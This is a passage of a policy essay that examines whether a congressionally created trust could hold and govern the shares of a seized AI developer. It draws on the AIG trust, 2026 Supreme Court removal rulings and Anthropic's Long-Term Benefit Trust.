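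The Sanders bill, introduced eleven days before the ruling, uses the same words to protect its commissioners. The AIG agreement similarly protected trustees by allowing the New York Fed to dismiss them only for causes such as dereliction. A court that thought the trustees exercised executive power would probably strike down either protection.

That could leave the public worse off than if there were no trust. When part of a law is unconstitutional, the Court usually strikes down that part and keeps the rest, an approach Roberts defended in a footnote. The trustees would still control 79.9 percent of the developer's votes, but the president could dismiss them for any reason. The White House would have the power Congress had tried to keep from it, and the trustees would still look independent.

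The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), it ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. A president needs a substantial reason to dismiss a governor, and must first explain the evidence and let the governor respond. The Court justified the exception by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control.

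Congress might try to get this protection for an AI trust by putting it under the Federal Reserve, where AIG's trust began. Roberts discouraged such ideas in another footnote, writing that the ruling did not mean Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy." Voting shares is not exactly regulation, but controlling an AI developer has very little to do with monetary policy. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* adds that the ruling leaves open whether a president can fire the heads of the regional reserve banks. A president with that power might be able to pressure trustees through the bank that appointed them.

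The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far, and suggests that courts may look for precedents from the country's early years when other officials seek the same protection. The early banks are a partial precedent. The government owned part of the First Bank, but private shareholders chose its directors, and the president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25. An AI trust could try to imitate this by letting private people choose most of its trustees. But the Court may not accept the comparison, because it valued the banks' independence for keeping politicians from manipulating money.

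Making the trustees inferior officers is a more realistic possibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not explicitly decide whether Congress can still protect such officers from removal by the president. Congress could, for instance, let a court appoint the trustees and put them under a supervisor. But it would have to give them less discretion than AIG's trustees had, and the president could probably dismiss the supervisor.

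### Goals without a price or a sale date

AIG's trustees could judge roughly how they were doing by the share price. People disagreed about which decisions would raise it, but the final sale showed the result in dollars. The trustees were also expected to sell the shares they held.

Those goals would not suit an AI developer. Trustees who wanted the highest price might welcome an early release because it could win customers, and they might not want to spend much on tests that mostly benefited the public. Congress would presumably tell the trustees to consider safety, national security and the public benefit instead.

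Officials could use those broader goals to defend all three orders. They could say that a new chief executive would improve security, that an early release would keep the country ahead of China, and that soldiers needed a model without limits. Some of their evidence would be classified, and trustees without clearances could not check it. An AIG trustee could have objected that an order would lower the value of the stake, but a trustee of the developer would have to argue that officials were wrong about national security. The appeals court in the Anthropic case deferred to the secretary on that subject.

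The trustees would also have no obvious reason to sell. A high share price would not be evidence that AI had become safe, and it might mean that the company's models had become more powerful. If the AIG Trust had never sold its shares, the agreement would have ended it 21 years after the death of the last of the original trustees' descendants who were alive on the day of signing. This is a standard legal formula, and it did not matter at AIG because the Trust lasted only two years. The same formula could let an AI trust with no duty to sell last for about a century.

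### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already has a private trust with goals other than profit. As the company described it in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, at first one of five and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Their purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

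The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better insulated from officials than AIG's trust was, because officials do not appoint its trustees, read their minutes or approve their decisions. The trustees do not hold public office, so the *Slaughter* ruling gives the president no power to dismiss them. They are also entitled to advance notice of certain major corporate actions, which would have helped AIG's trustees.

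Anthropic's trust controls the company much as AIG's trustees controlled AIG, by choosing directors, so it has the same limits. It could not prevent Hegseth from designating the company a supply chain risk. It could matter if directors wanted to give in to such pressure, because the trustees could replace the ones they had elected. The trustees did not need to do this in February 2026, because Amodei refused the Pentagon himself.

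A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent. This gives investors a remedy if the trustees behave badly, but a government that took 79.9 percent of the votes might also be able to abolish the trust, depending on the majority required. Congress could also override the trust in the law that authorized the seizure.

### The case for a trust, and how to strengthen it

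The best argument for a trust is that it would slow the easiest form of control. If officials owned the shares, they could respond to a refusal by replacing the board and then the chief executive. Trustees would have to meet, take advice and vote. Meanwhile, directors could object, employees could talk to reporters, and members of Congress could ask questions. Hegseth gave Anthropic only three days, so even a few weeks' delay could matter.

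Trustees would also have a lawful reason to refuse White House demands. A manager who refuses can seem insubordinate, but trustees can say that the law requires them to use their own judgment. If officials then dismissed them, the public would at least know there had been a disagreement.

Congress could strengthen the trust in several ways without relying on protection from dismissal:

- It could require all three trustees to be in office before they replaced a director, and require them to be unanimous. A president who fired two trustees could not then use the third to take over the board. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums and supermajorities among the tools that Congress still has after *Slaughter*, but warns that they can leave a body unable to act.
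- It could require officials to put their requests to the trustees in writing, and the trustees to publish them. Classified requests could go to congressional committees.
- It could forbid certain votes. The law might say, for example, that trustees may not remove a director for refusing to release a model that had failed a specified safety test.

The ban on certain votes may be the most valuable of these changes, because it would also bind any trustees the president appointed after firing the first ones. The AIG agreement dictated four votes in advance, so there is precedent. But Congress would have to write a clear test, and AI changes so quickly that the test might soon be out of date.

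### The case against a trust, and what would answer it

The most serious danger of a trust is that it could falsely reassure voters and legislators. In the hypothetical, officials could seek an early release or the end of a military limit without a vote of the trustees. Voters who heard that independent trustees controlled the developer might still conclude that politicians could not interfere with it. Legislators who thought the trust had solved the problem might not pass laws on surveillance or autonomous weapons, which would bind officials no matter who owned the company.

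Congress could give the trustees more authority. The developer's charter could require their consent before it released its most powerful models or changed its limits on military use. But deciding more about safety and defense would make the trustees look more like officers exercising executive power, and make it more likely that the president could dismiss them. Trustees who only elected directors would be more likely to stay independent but would have less influence over the decisions people care about most.

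The other objection is that nobody elected the trustees. Roberts made a similar complaint about independent agencies in *Slaughter*, where he argued that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." Thayer's objection to a vendor that limits the military would also apply to three trustees who limited it indirectly. The trustees might use poor judgment, and the AIG hearing of May 2009 showed how little Congress can learn from trustees who meet in private and rely on others for information.

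Senate confirmation, published votes and an inspector general would help. So would a technical staff with security clearances, because trustees who cannot evaluate a model have to trust either the developer or the officials pressuring the company. The trust could also expire after four or five years unless Congress voted to renew it. That would give voters a regular chance to object and might help persuade a court that the government's control was temporary. But officials could wait for the deadline or bargain over renewal.

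None of these changes would stop officials from using contracts, clearances or emergency powers against a developer whose trustees had refused their demands. Congress would have to restrict those powers separately, for instance by prohibiting agencies from excluding the company in retaliation for a trustee's vote. It might be reluctant, since a Congress that had just seized an AI developer for national security would probably want the Pentagon to be able to use the developer's models.
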